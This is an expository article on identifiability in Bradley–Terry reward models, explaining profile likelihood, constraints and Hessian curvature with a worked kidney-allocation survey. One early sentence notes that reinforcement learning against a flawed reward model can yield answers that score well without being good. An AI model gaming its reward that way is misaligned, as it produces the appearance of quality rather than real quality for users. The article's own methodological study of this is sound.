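# Profile likelihood and Hessian checks for weakly determined parameters in reward models learned from human preferences

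## How a reward function is fitted to pairwise choices

A reward model is a function fitted to human choices that gives each option a score, with higher scores meant to go with preferred options. The options can be two answers from a chatbot, or two patients waiting for the same kidney. A statistical procedure estimates the function's parameters from the choices, and readers often take the estimates as a statement of what people value. Standard tools for checking whether the choices determine the parameters precisely enough for that include the Hessian, which measures how fast the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and the profile likelihood, for which the analyst holds one parameter at a chosen value, refits all the others and records the loss of fit. Both start from the same fitting procedure, which can be worked through by hand on a small example.

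Reward models are best known from the training of language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. A developer first trains a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it further on demonstrations of good answers. Demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better. So annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their comparisons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make this quantity large:

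expected reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The constant τ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the model as it stood before this stage. Without that penalty, training can exploit flaws in the reward model and produce answers that score well without being good. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, do not fit a separate reward model.

A single comparison provides very little information. In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the prompt asked who the South African president is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, perhaps for its accuracy, length or caution. The dataset records the preference but not the reason, so inferring the reason requires many comparisons.

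### The Bradley–Terry model and the best fit

The standard model of pairwise choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Write r(A) for the reward of option A. The model sets the log-odds of preferring A to B equal to the reward difference:

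log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B)

Solved for the probability, this is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

People choose A 50% of the time when the reward difference is 0, about 73% when it is 1, about 88% when it is 2, and about 95% when it is 3.

Many papers use positive "strengths" instead, where p(A) = exp(r(A)) and the probability of choosing A is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). This is the same model. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, or equivalently ratios of strengths, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change them. Analysts therefore pick one option as a reference and set its reward to zero.

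To fit the model, take any candidate set of rewards and work out the probability it gives to each choice that people actually made. The product of those probabilities is the likelihood. Its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to handle:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option), over all recorded choices

The best fit, called the maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of rewards that maximizes this sum. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the choices are independent, which is a simplification when people differ and the same person makes many of the choices.

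Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three patients. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, so the rewards are 0, −0.56 and −0.92. The fitted model predicts 64%, 71% and 59% for the three pairs. These are close to the observed percentages but don't match them exactly, because the model has only two free parameters to fit three percentages. Apart from rounding, the model's expected total wins for each patient do match the observed totals of 135 for a, 95 for b and 70 for c. If all three rewards were equal, the log-likelihood would be 300 × log(½), or −207.9. At the best fit it is −193.2, its maximum.

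### Three kinds of parameter

In the example, every option has its own score. With n options, fixing one score as the reference leaves n − 1 free parameters. Rankings of chatbots often have this form, with each chatbot as an option. The scores cover only the options that people compared and can't be used to explain why one of them did well.

To get at the why, analysts describe each option by stated features and make the reward a weighted sum of them:

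r(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + wₖxₖ(A)

In this linear reward model, the reward difference between two options depends only on their feature differences, and fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on those differences. The weight w₁ is the change in an option's log-odds of being preferred when the first feature increases by one unit, all else equal. Such weights are naturally read as priorities. For instance, *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear preference model with 50 features to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and treats the features with the largest coefficients as the most influential for judging quality. In its table of these coefficients, "includes educational content" has a coefficient of 0.283 and "implies a misunderstanding" has one of −0.215.

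The reward models that developers use to train language models are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters. The developer replaces the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a "head" that produces a single score. The head is also a weighted sum, but its inputs are the network's internal activations. According to Liu and colleagues, there are 4,096 of these inputs for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Nobody specified these features in advance, and training usually changes the network underneath the head too, so the features change while their weights are being estimated.

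Researchers interpret individual weights even here. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Feature 36785 is labeled "Guidance and support" and has a weight of +3.60 × 10⁻⁴ in the head. The sign is easy to interpret, but the size means little without knowing how strongly the feature typically activates, because doubling the activations and halving the weight would give the same reward.

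### The kidney-allocation survey

A survey about kidney patients is a good test case because it is small enough to recompute and its weights have an obvious moral interpretation. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. A program looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break these ties using public judgments about which patients should come first.

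They began by asking 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Age came up most often, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers turned each into a choice between two levels:

- 30 or 70 years old
- one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, before diagnosis
- no other major health problems, or skin cancer in remission

Three attributes with two levels each make eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people, recruited on the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose who should get the kidney in every pair, for a total of 8,092 choices. The pairs came in random order, and half of the participants saw the two patients in each pair in reversed positions.

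The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model twice, once with a separate score for every profile and once with scores built from the three attributes. They published both sets of scores as strengths, with the most popular profile at 1. The table adds the rewards, which are the logarithms of the strengths, in brackets.

| Profile | Patient | Share of comparisons won | Separate score (reward) | Attribute-based score (reward) |
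|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 2 | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 (−2.27) | 0.1318 (−2.03) |
| 3 | 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 (−1.44) | 0.2911 (−1.23) |
| 4 | 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 (−3.33) | 0.0384 (−3.26) |
| 5 | 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 (−2.66) | 0.0890 (−2.42) |
| 6 | 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 (−4.48) | 0.0117 (−4.45) |
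| 7 | 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 (−3.73) | 0.0259 (−3.65) |
| 8 | 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 (−5.89) | 0.0034 (−5.68) |

The last column differs from the published table because the attribute-based values make sense only when read in profile order, 1 to 8, and the published rows run in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 8. Rewards add in a linear model, so strengths multiply. The strength of the young heavy drinker with cancer must therefore equal the strength for heavy drinking times the strength for cancer. In profile order it does, since 0.1318 × 0.2911 = 0.0384. With the row labels as printed, the product is still 0.0384, but the entry for that patient is 0.0890. The remaining profiles also follow this multiplication rule in profile order.

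The raw vote counts support the same conclusion. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), the thesis behind the article, lists the votes for all 28 pairs. Respondents chose light drinkers with cancer over healthy heavy drinkers by 201 to 88 when both patients were 30, and by 199 to 90 when both were 70. The printed labels would make the penalty for cancer larger than the penalty for heavy drinking, which contradicts both results.

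Three weights on the log-odds scale therefore summarize the attribute-based fit: about −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for cancer in remission. Together they predict the vote for any pair of patients. For example, a patient who differs from a healthy 30-year-old who drinks little only in being 70 should win about 8% of the time. In the actual vote, the 70-year-old received 22 of 289 votes, just under 8%.

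The published fit includes an extra random error for each option, which allows two options with the same features to differ in reward. The software's manual, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), gives the attribute formula with this term. Fitting the three weights to the raw counts without the error term gives about −2.40, −2.00 and −1.20, so including it hardly changes the estimates.

The three weights also make the penalty for cancer the same for every patient. In the separate scores, the penalty is 1.44 for a young light drinker, 1.06 for a young heavy drinker, 1.07 for an old light drinker and 1.41 for an old heavy drinker. The single weight of −1.23 is a compromise among these four numbers.

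### What it means to interpret a weight

Freedman concluded that participants seemed to weight age more heavily than drinking, and drinking more heavily than general health. In the model, where cancer represents general health, the second comparison means that the drinking weight is further below zero than the cancer weight. The gap between them is 0.79, which implies that a light drinker with cancer is chosen over a healthy heavy drinker of the same age about 69% of the time. The corresponding shares in the two votes above are 70% and 69%.

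One might make the stronger claim that age counts for twice as much as cancer, since 2.42 is roughly twice 1.23. For that, the data must determine the ratio of the two weights, whereas the earlier claim needed only their order. Both claims also depend on the levels in the survey. The drinking weight measures the contrast between one drink a month and five a day, and a milder contrast would presumably have given a smaller number. Freedman and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other behaviours or illnesses. They call the study a proof of concept and do not advocate using its weights in a real exchange.

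The top profile's score is more than four times that of the young light drinker with cancer, but they deny that saving the first patient is therefore more than four times as important. The score reflects how reliably people pick one patient over the other, and nearly everyone might agree on a choice even if they think the moral difference is small.

Even a modest interpretation of the fitted weights can go wrong, because other values may explain the same choices almost as well. Fitting software reports one best value per weight whether it is given 8,092 choices or 28. In the three-patient example, the best fit puts b above c. Forcing b and c to have equal rewards and refitting lowers the log-likelihood from −193.2 to −195.4, which makes the observed votes about nine times less probable. Whether that is enough to conclude that people prefer b to c depends on how large a drop chance alone would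 produce. Similarly, the kidney survey does not support the claim that drinking counts for more than cancer if some set of weights in which it counts for no more makes the 8,092 choices nearly as probable as the best fit does.

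## Parameters that no data could fix and parameters that these data do not fix

Two sets of weights can explain the same choices about equally well for two reasons. In structural non-identifiability, the model gives every possible choice exactly the same probability under both sets, so no number of further choices could tell them apart. In practical non-identifiability, the probabilities differ, but the choices collected are too few or too similar to rule out either set. Collecting more choices of the same kind can fix only this second problem.

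### Definitions and remedies

The exact definitions come from systems biology, where researchers fit equations for the reactions inside a cell to measurements of only some of the molecules. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, define a parameter as structurally identifiable if any two parameter settings with the same model output must agree on it. The output of a preference model is its set of choice probabilities. So a parameter θᵢ is structurally identifiable if, for any two settings θ and θ′,

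P(A over B) is the same under θ and θ′ for every pair in the study's design ⟹ θᵢ = θ′ᵢ

Before collecting any preferences, an analyst can check by algebra whether a parameter can change, alone or along with others, without changing any choice probability. If every option has a free score, no data can fix the score of A, because adding 5 to every score changes it but leaves every probability the same. Data can fix some parameters only among nearby settings. For example, swapping two units of a neural network gives the same function with different weights.

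Practical non-identifiability depends on the votes as well as the model. Its definition uses the deviance, which is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit when one quantity is fixed at a chosen value and everything else is refitted. The likelihood-based interval contains every value whose deviance is below a threshold, usually 3.84 for 95% confidence. In the three-patient example, forcing b and c to have equal rewards gives a deviance of about 4.4, so the 95% interval for the gap between their rewards just excludes zero.

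Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (2009), call a parameter practically non-identifiable if its confidence interval is infinite in at least one direction even though the likelihood has a unique maximum. Wieland and colleagues use the term for a parameter whose interval is infinite but would become finite with more measurements of the same kind.

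A single pair of options is enough to show the possibilities.

| Quantity | Votes for A and B | Best fit | 95% interval | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A, with no reference option | any | not unique | −∞ to ∞ | structurally non-identifiable |
| Reward difference, A minus B | 5 and 0 | infinite | 0.76 to ∞ | practically non-identifiable |
| Reward difference, A minus B | 5 and 1 | 1.61 | −0.22 to 4.56 | weakly determined |
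| Reward difference, A minus B | 50 and 10 | 1.61 | 0.97 to 2.35 | determined well enough to put A ahead |

The unanimous vote does not quite meet Raue and colleagues' definition, because the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows and never reaches a maximum. It does meet Wieland and colleagues' definition, because adding one vote for B makes the interval finite. Even with that vote included, the six votes are compatible with anything from 45% to 99% of people preferring A. The reward difference is then identifiable but weakly determined, because its interval is finite but too wide to support the claim that most people prefer A.

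Usage varies on this last point. Maclaren (2025) describes practical identifiability as whether finite, noisy observations allow sufficiently precise estimates, and the vote of five to one could fail that test too. It is useful to keep the terms apart because whether an interval is finite depends on the model, the data and the confidence level, whereas whether an estimate is "sufficiently precise" also depends on the claim someone wants to make. For example, sixty votes are enough to show that A is ahead, but not whether A's support is nearer 75% or 90%.

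Raue and colleagues argue that only a qualitatively new measurement can resolve a structural non-identifiability, because the same parameter settings would still fit equally well if the old measurement were made more precise. More or better data of the existing kind will resolve a practical non-identifiability. If a parameter is weakly determined, the analyst can collect more data or make a weaker claim. For example, the vote of five to one supports the statement that no large majority prefers B.

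An analyst can also simplify the model, for example by fixing a troublesome parameter at a chosen value. Wieland and colleagues warn that this can make a model's predictions less meaningful. The remaining intervals may shrink, but part of the precision comes from the analyst's decision.

### Constants that cancel

The constant shared by all scores is the basic structural non-identifiability of the Bradley–Terry model, and setting one reference option to zero removes it. One reference is not enough for chatbot data, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. If x is the prompt and y an answer, then r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give identical choice probabilities for any function c, so the zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt separately, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Similarly, in any survey whose options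 fall into groups that nobody compares with each other, each group has its own free constant. A single comparison across two groups would begin to constrain the difference between their constants.

In a linear reward model, a feature that takes the same value for both answers to every prompt, such as the prompt's topic, also cancels from the reward difference, so its weight could be anything. The weight on a combination such as "cites a source when the topic is medical" may still be identifiable.

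*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small example in which a machine has low or high mileage and its owner can keep or replace the engine. Rawat starts from known rewards, computes the behaviour they lead to under direct preference optimization, and then recovers rewards from that behaviour.

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
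| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

In both columns, keeping the engine is worth 1.5 more than replacing it at low mileage and 0.7 more at high mileage. But the recovered rewards are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, so they wrongly make keeping the engine worth more at high mileage than at low mileage. Preferences between keeping and replacing would not reveal this error.

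The per-prompt constant matters when developers use reward scores to pick the best answers from a large pool covering many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public set of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They selected the 30% of answers with the highest raw scores, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The subtraction can't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models.

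The raw levels were still somewhat informative, since the raw scores selected answers rated 3.20 to 3.33 on average, against 2.83 for a random selection. The largest loss came from a model whose developers had trained it only on pairwise preferences. Presumably the network carried over what it had learned about good answers from one prompt to another, but the pairwise likelihood did not require it to. A second network with the same score differences within each prompt but useless levels would have fitted the preferences equally well, so ratings were needed to show that these levels were useful.

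Ratings are a new kind of measurement because each one gives a level for a single answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained three otherwise matched versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. One learned each prompt's correct average rating, one learned averages shuffled between prompts, and one had no target for the average. The version with correct averages selected answers rated 0.111 points higher than those selected by the shuffled version and 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without averages. Its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower than that of the version without averages, at 75.3% against 76.1%, so choosing between these two by comparing only answers to the same prompt would have favored the one that selected lower-rated answers.

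*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the same remedy to a model in which each answer has an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone do not fix the average or the spread, but the paper proves that adding two probabilities for each individual answer, which it calls anchors, is enough to fix them.

### Choices between sequences of actions

Sometimes people compare short clips of a robot or game character instead of finished answers. The reward then attaches to each step, and the usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare this with a model in which people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

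regret of a clip = Σ [value of acting optimally from here − value of taking this action and then acting optimally]

They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices between all pairs of clips of a given length always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) as the true one, even if the two functions differ. Regret-driven choices meet this standard because a clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. The clips at the top of the ranking therefore show which actions are optimal in each situation.

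Choices driven by summed reward can fail in three settings:

- **Choices without noise.** Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. People who compare outcomes rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. They would do the same if the win were worth 9. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so the best action changes while the choices don't.
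- **Tasks that can end early.** Suppose a character loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but the character now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.
- **An unknown discount factor.** This factor sets how much later rewards count. It has no effect on the summed reward of a one-step clip, so one-step clips provide no information about it, although it can change which policy is best.

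The result for regret depends on people judging by regret, which requires them to recognize good decisions. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple delivery game and found that the regret model predicted them better than summed reward did. This supports the assumption for an easy game whose rules people can learn, but the assumption is less secure for harder tasks.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use

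An ambiguous reward is harmless if every candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce in unlimited quantity, and g(R) the thing someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if

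f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all reward functions R₁ and R₂

They then work out which changes to a reward function would not affect each kind of data. For noisy comparisons, this depends heavily on what people compare. If people compare clips of any length, including a single step against no steps, their choices fix the reward of every possible step. This is consistent with Knox and colleagues because their clips have equal lengths. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the sum for a long clip more than for a short one, so comparisons between clips of different lengths can detect it.

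If people compare only complete sequences from the start, another freedom remains, called potential shaping. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state and changes the reward of each step as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 5 when a delivery robot is holding a parcel and 0 otherwise, picking up the parcel earns an extra 5γ, and handing it over one step later earns 5 less. After discounting, the two changes cancel exactly, so the best policy stays the same. But someone who interprets the reward for picking up the parcel as how much people value that action could get almost any number, depending on Φ.

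Skalse and colleagues find that, across the data sources they study, most ambiguities are harmless for finding an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. The main exception is noise-free comparisons, which give the order of outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps between them, as the risky action illustrates. Noisy choices also contain information about these sizes if people err more often when the gap is small and the model describes this noise correctly.

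Ambiguity in the reward can matter much more in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, and the data are demonstrations by an expert who cares about average reward. Rewards of 0 and 10 for the two places explain the demonstrations as well as 10 and 0 do, since both average 5. If the action always leads to the first place in the new environment, one reward function values it at 0 and the other at 10. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, data of this kind can leave the action's expected reward there entirely undetermined.

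Their theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. The ambiguity that remains under these assumptions is the least an analyst can expect, because a real survey adds practical non-identifiability and misspecification.

### Fixing the constant

Software can make the scores sum to zero instead of setting one option's score to zero. Both choices give the same fit but different standard errors, which estimate how much each score would vary if the survey were run again. The table shows this for the three patients, with standard errors in brackets. Without intermediate rounding, c's reward relative to a is −0.91 rather than −0.92.

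| | a set to zero | c set to zero | Scores sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a | 0 (0) | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.49 (0.10) |
| Score of b | −0.56 (0.17) | 0.35 (0.17) | −0.07 (0.10) |
| Score of c | −0.91 (0.18) | 0 (0) | −0.42 (0.10) |
| a minus b | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.56 (0.17) |
| a minus c | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.18) |
| b minus c | 0.35 (0.17) | 0.35 (0.17) | 0.35 (0.17) |

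The standard error for a is zero in the first column because the analyst chose that score, not because the survey measured it perfectly. Treating the errors of two scores as independent can also give the wrong standard error for their difference. For b minus c, it would give 0.25 in the first column and 0.14 in the last, but the correct figure is 0.17 in both.

The effect is stronger when people rarely compare the reference option. Suppose the rewards were the same but people had compared c only five times with each of the others. With c set to zero, the standard errors of a and b would both be about 0.68. Judged by those errors alone, a and b would look impossible to separate, but the standard error of their difference would be only 0.21.

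Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, found this in a survey of 52 members of a university department, who made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The software used "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the list, although only eight comparisons involved it. Every other activity's score then had a very wide interval. When the scores were instead constrained to sum to zero, "Virtual Meeting" had the wide interval and most of the others had fairly narrow ones.

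Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance of the scores, and they recommend it. The rule is the better default for a chart of scores, but it adds no information about preferences. It also makes each score depend on which other options are in the survey, so adding one very unpopular option would raise all the existing scores. For a claim about two options, the analyst should report the difference between their scores, with the standard error of that difference.

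Ratios of scores are especially misleading because they depend on where zero is set. For the same votes and fitted probabilities, c's score is about 1.6 times b's if a's score is set to zero, but six times b's if the scores are made to sum to zero.

Interpreting a reward function is one way of using it, so the condition of Skalse and colleagues applies. A quantity is a candidate for interpretation only if it has the same value under all reward functions that no amount of such data could distinguish. The gap between two kidney patients' scores qualifies, and so does the drinking weight, which is a gap between two levels of drinking. The score of one patient alone does not qualify, and neither does a comparison between the scores of answers to different prompts when the data contain only pairwise choices within prompts. If the annotators' reliability is also unknown, the size of a gap does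 not qualify either, because larger rewards and noisier annotators can produce the same choices. A quantity that qualifies can still be weakly determined by the data collected. After five unanimous votes, the difference between A and B qualified, but its interval still had no upper end.

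## The Hessian: curvature at the best fit

Votes of 5 to 1 and 50 to 10 give the same best fit, a reward difference of 1.61, but the log-likelihood falls away from its maximum ten times as fast after the larger vote. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the best fit, measures this curvature. With several weights, it also shows how far a change in one can make up for a change in another. Software can compute it from a single fit, so it usually takes less computation than any other check on whether the choices determine the weights.

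### Deriving the formula

Take one comparison between options A and B in a linear reward model. Let d be the list of feature differences, A's minus B's, so that the reward difference is

z = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

and the probability of choosing A is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. The comparison adds −log p to the negative log-likelihood in the first case and −log(1 − p) in the second. Since p grows at the rate p(1 − p) as z grows, both cases give

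first derivative with respect to z = p − y

second derivative with respect to z = p(1 − p)

A unit change in the weight wⱼ changes z by dⱼ, so each differentiation with respect to a weight brings in one feature difference. The entry in row j and column k is therefore p(1 − p)dⱼdₖ, added up over all comparisons. In matrix notation,

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where d dᵀ, the outer product of d with itself, is the table of all products dⱼdₖ. If v is a small change in the weights, the resulting deviance is approximately

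vᵀHv = Σ p(1 − p)(d · v)²

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single choice. It is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly, and falls to 0.09 when 90% agree, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a label is most informative about the reward difference near an even split. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a near-certain choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player.

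The other factor, (d · v)², measures how far the change in weights moves the reward difference. If it is zero for every pair, the curvature in that direction is zero. If the kidney survey had always shown two patients of the same age, the Hessian's row and column for age would contain only zeros, no matter how many people voted. Features that always change together also produce a direction with zero curvature, even though each of them varies.

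Two nearly identical answers split annotators evenly but add little curvature, because their feature differences are close to zero. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) conclude in *PILAF* that a useful comparison needs answers of similar quality that would also push the parameters in clearly different directions.

For a single feature, the information per vote, d²p(1 − p), is largest when about 92% of people choose the same option. The kidney survey's comparison between patients aged 30 and 70 who are otherwise identical is almost exactly at this maximum. If every year counts equally, a ten-year age difference would have divided people more evenly but given only about a fifth as much information.

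### The kidney survey worked through

Freedman and colleagues collected 289 votes on each of 28 pairs of patients. The pairs fall into 13 kinds, depending on how the first patient differs from the second. In the table, "less healthy" means only the first patient has had cancer, and "healthier" means only the second has. The predicted shares are calculated from the three published weights.

| First patient, compared with the second | Pairs | Predicted share for the first | p(1 − p) |
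|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4 | 8.2% | 0.075 |
| Heavier drinker | 4 | 11.6% | 0.103 |
| Less healthy | 4 | 22.5% | 0.175 |
| Older, heavier drinker | 2 | 1.2% | 0.011 |
| Older, lighter drinker | 2 | 40.3% | 0.241 |
| Older, less healthy | 2 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| Older, healthier | 2 | 23.4% | 0.179 |
| Heavier drinker, less healthy | 2 | 3.7% | 0.036 |
| Heavier drinker, healthier | 2 | 31.2% | 0.215 |
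| Older, heavier drinker, less healthy | 1 | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| Older, heavier drinker, healthier | 1 | 3.9% | 0.037 |
| Older, lighter drinker, less healthy | 1 | 16.4% | 0.137 |
| Older, lighter drinker, healthier | 1 | 69.9% | 0.210 |

Every feature difference is 1, 0 or −1, so the diagonal entry for age adds up p(1 − p) over the 16 pairs in which age differs:

289 × [4(0.075) + 2(0.011 + 0.241 + 0.025 + 0.179) + 0.003 + 0.037 + 0.137 + 0.210] ≈ 463

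The two pairs that compare an old light drinker with a young heavy drinker contribute 30% of this total. The two that compare an old heavy drinker with a young light drinker contribute just over 1%, because hardly anyone chose the older patient.

In the entry for age and drinking, a pair counts as positive if the older patient drinks more and negative if they drink less. Voters split more evenly on the negative pairs, so these outweigh the positive pairs and the entry is −221. The other entries are calculated the same way.

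| | Age | Drinking | Cancer | Curvature once the other weights adjust | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 463 | −221 | −120 | 323 | 0.056 |
| Drinking | −221 | 521 | −92 | 375 | 0.052 |
| Cancer | −120 | −92 | 577 | 491 | 0.045 |

These figures use the published weights. Using the weights fitted without the extra random error would change each entry of the matrix by at most about 2%.

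The fourth column of numbers matters because a diagonal entry gives the curvature for one weight while the others stay fixed. Suppose the age weight moves from −2.42 to −2.52. With the other weights fixed, the deviance is 463 × 0.1², or 4.6, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. But the fit improves if the drinking weight also falls by 0.047 and the cancer weight by 0.028. The model then better matches people's near-even choices between older light drinkers and younger heavy drinkers, and the deviance drops to 3.2, below the threshold.

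The curvature that remains after this adjustment is the Schur complement:

H(age, age) − hᵀ G⁻¹ h = 462.6 − 139.2 = 323.4

Here h contains the two entries that link age to the other weights, and G is the block of the matrix for drinking and cancer. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) uses the remaining curvature to test individual parameters. If this curvature is zero, the other parameters can fully compensate for a change in the tested one, at least close to the best fit.

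The standard error is one over the square root of the remaining curvature, which is 0.056 for age. Using 463 instead would give 0.046, which is too small. Inverting the whole matrix and taking the square roots of the inverse's diagonal entries gives the same standard errors. A curvature-based interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −2.53 to −2.31.

The inverse Hessian also gives a standard error for any linear combination of the weights, √(aᵀH⁻¹a), where a is the vector of multipliers. The drinking weight is 0.79 more negative than the cancer weight, with a standard error of 0.057. The interval for this gap runs from 0.68 to 0.90, which supports the claim that drinking counted for more than cancer in this survey. The age weight differs from twice the cancer weight by only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.09, so the votes are compatible with age counting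 exactly twice as much as cancer.

All of these standard errors are probably too small because their calculation assumes that each person's 28 choices are independent. Robust standard errors would be safer.

### Finding the loose combination

Individual standard errors can hide which combination of weights the data leave open. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in which the matrix stretches a change in the weights without turning it:

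Hv = λv

Each eigenvector of the Hessian has an eigenvalue λ. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector of length 1 gives a deviance of about λt², and the standard error in that direction is 1/√λ. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) explain in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that when an eigenvalue is small, the combination of parameters along its eigenvector can change a great deal with little effect on the model's behaviour.

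| Eigenvalue | Age | Drinking | Cancer | Standard error in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.070 |
| 637 | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.92 | 0.040 |
| 716 | −0.68 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.037 |

In the kidney survey, the smallest eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which all three weights change almost exactly in proportion to their values, so the least certain quantity is the overall size of the three penalties. The largest eigenvalue belongs mainly to the contrast between drinking and age, which people judged directly whenever they compared an old light drinker with a young heavy drinker. Even the overall size is not weakly determined, since its standard error is only about 2% of its value.

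The eigenvectors are more useful when some eigenvalues are close to zero. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a combination of parameters can have a small variance even when the individual parameters have large ones. This was true of the scores of a and b when the rarely compared patient c was the reference. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the curvature provides no information about the corresponding combination.

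### Observed and expected information

The Hessian computed from the observed data is called the observed information. If the model is correct, its expected value is the Fisher information. In a linear reward model, the two are identical at any given weights because the label y does not appear in p(1 − p)d dᵀ. The labels still matter because they determine the best-fit weights.

This changes if the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, as in a neural network. The feature difference d gives way to g, the list of first derivatives of the reward difference, and a second sum appears:

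H = Σ p(1 − p) g gᵀ + Σ (p − y) × (matrix of second derivatives of the reward difference)

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) derives both sums for a pairwise preference loss and then drops the second, a common simplification called the Gauss–Newton approximation. If the model is correct, y equals p on average at the true parameters, so the second sum has an expected value of zero there. The first sum is therefore the Fisher information.

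In a particular dataset, however, the second sum need not be small, even at an optimum (*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, 2026). If many people vote on the same pair and the model predicts their average choice well, the values of p − y mostly cancel. If each pair has only one label, every p − y stays well away from zero unless the choice was almost certain, and any cancelling must happen across different pairs.

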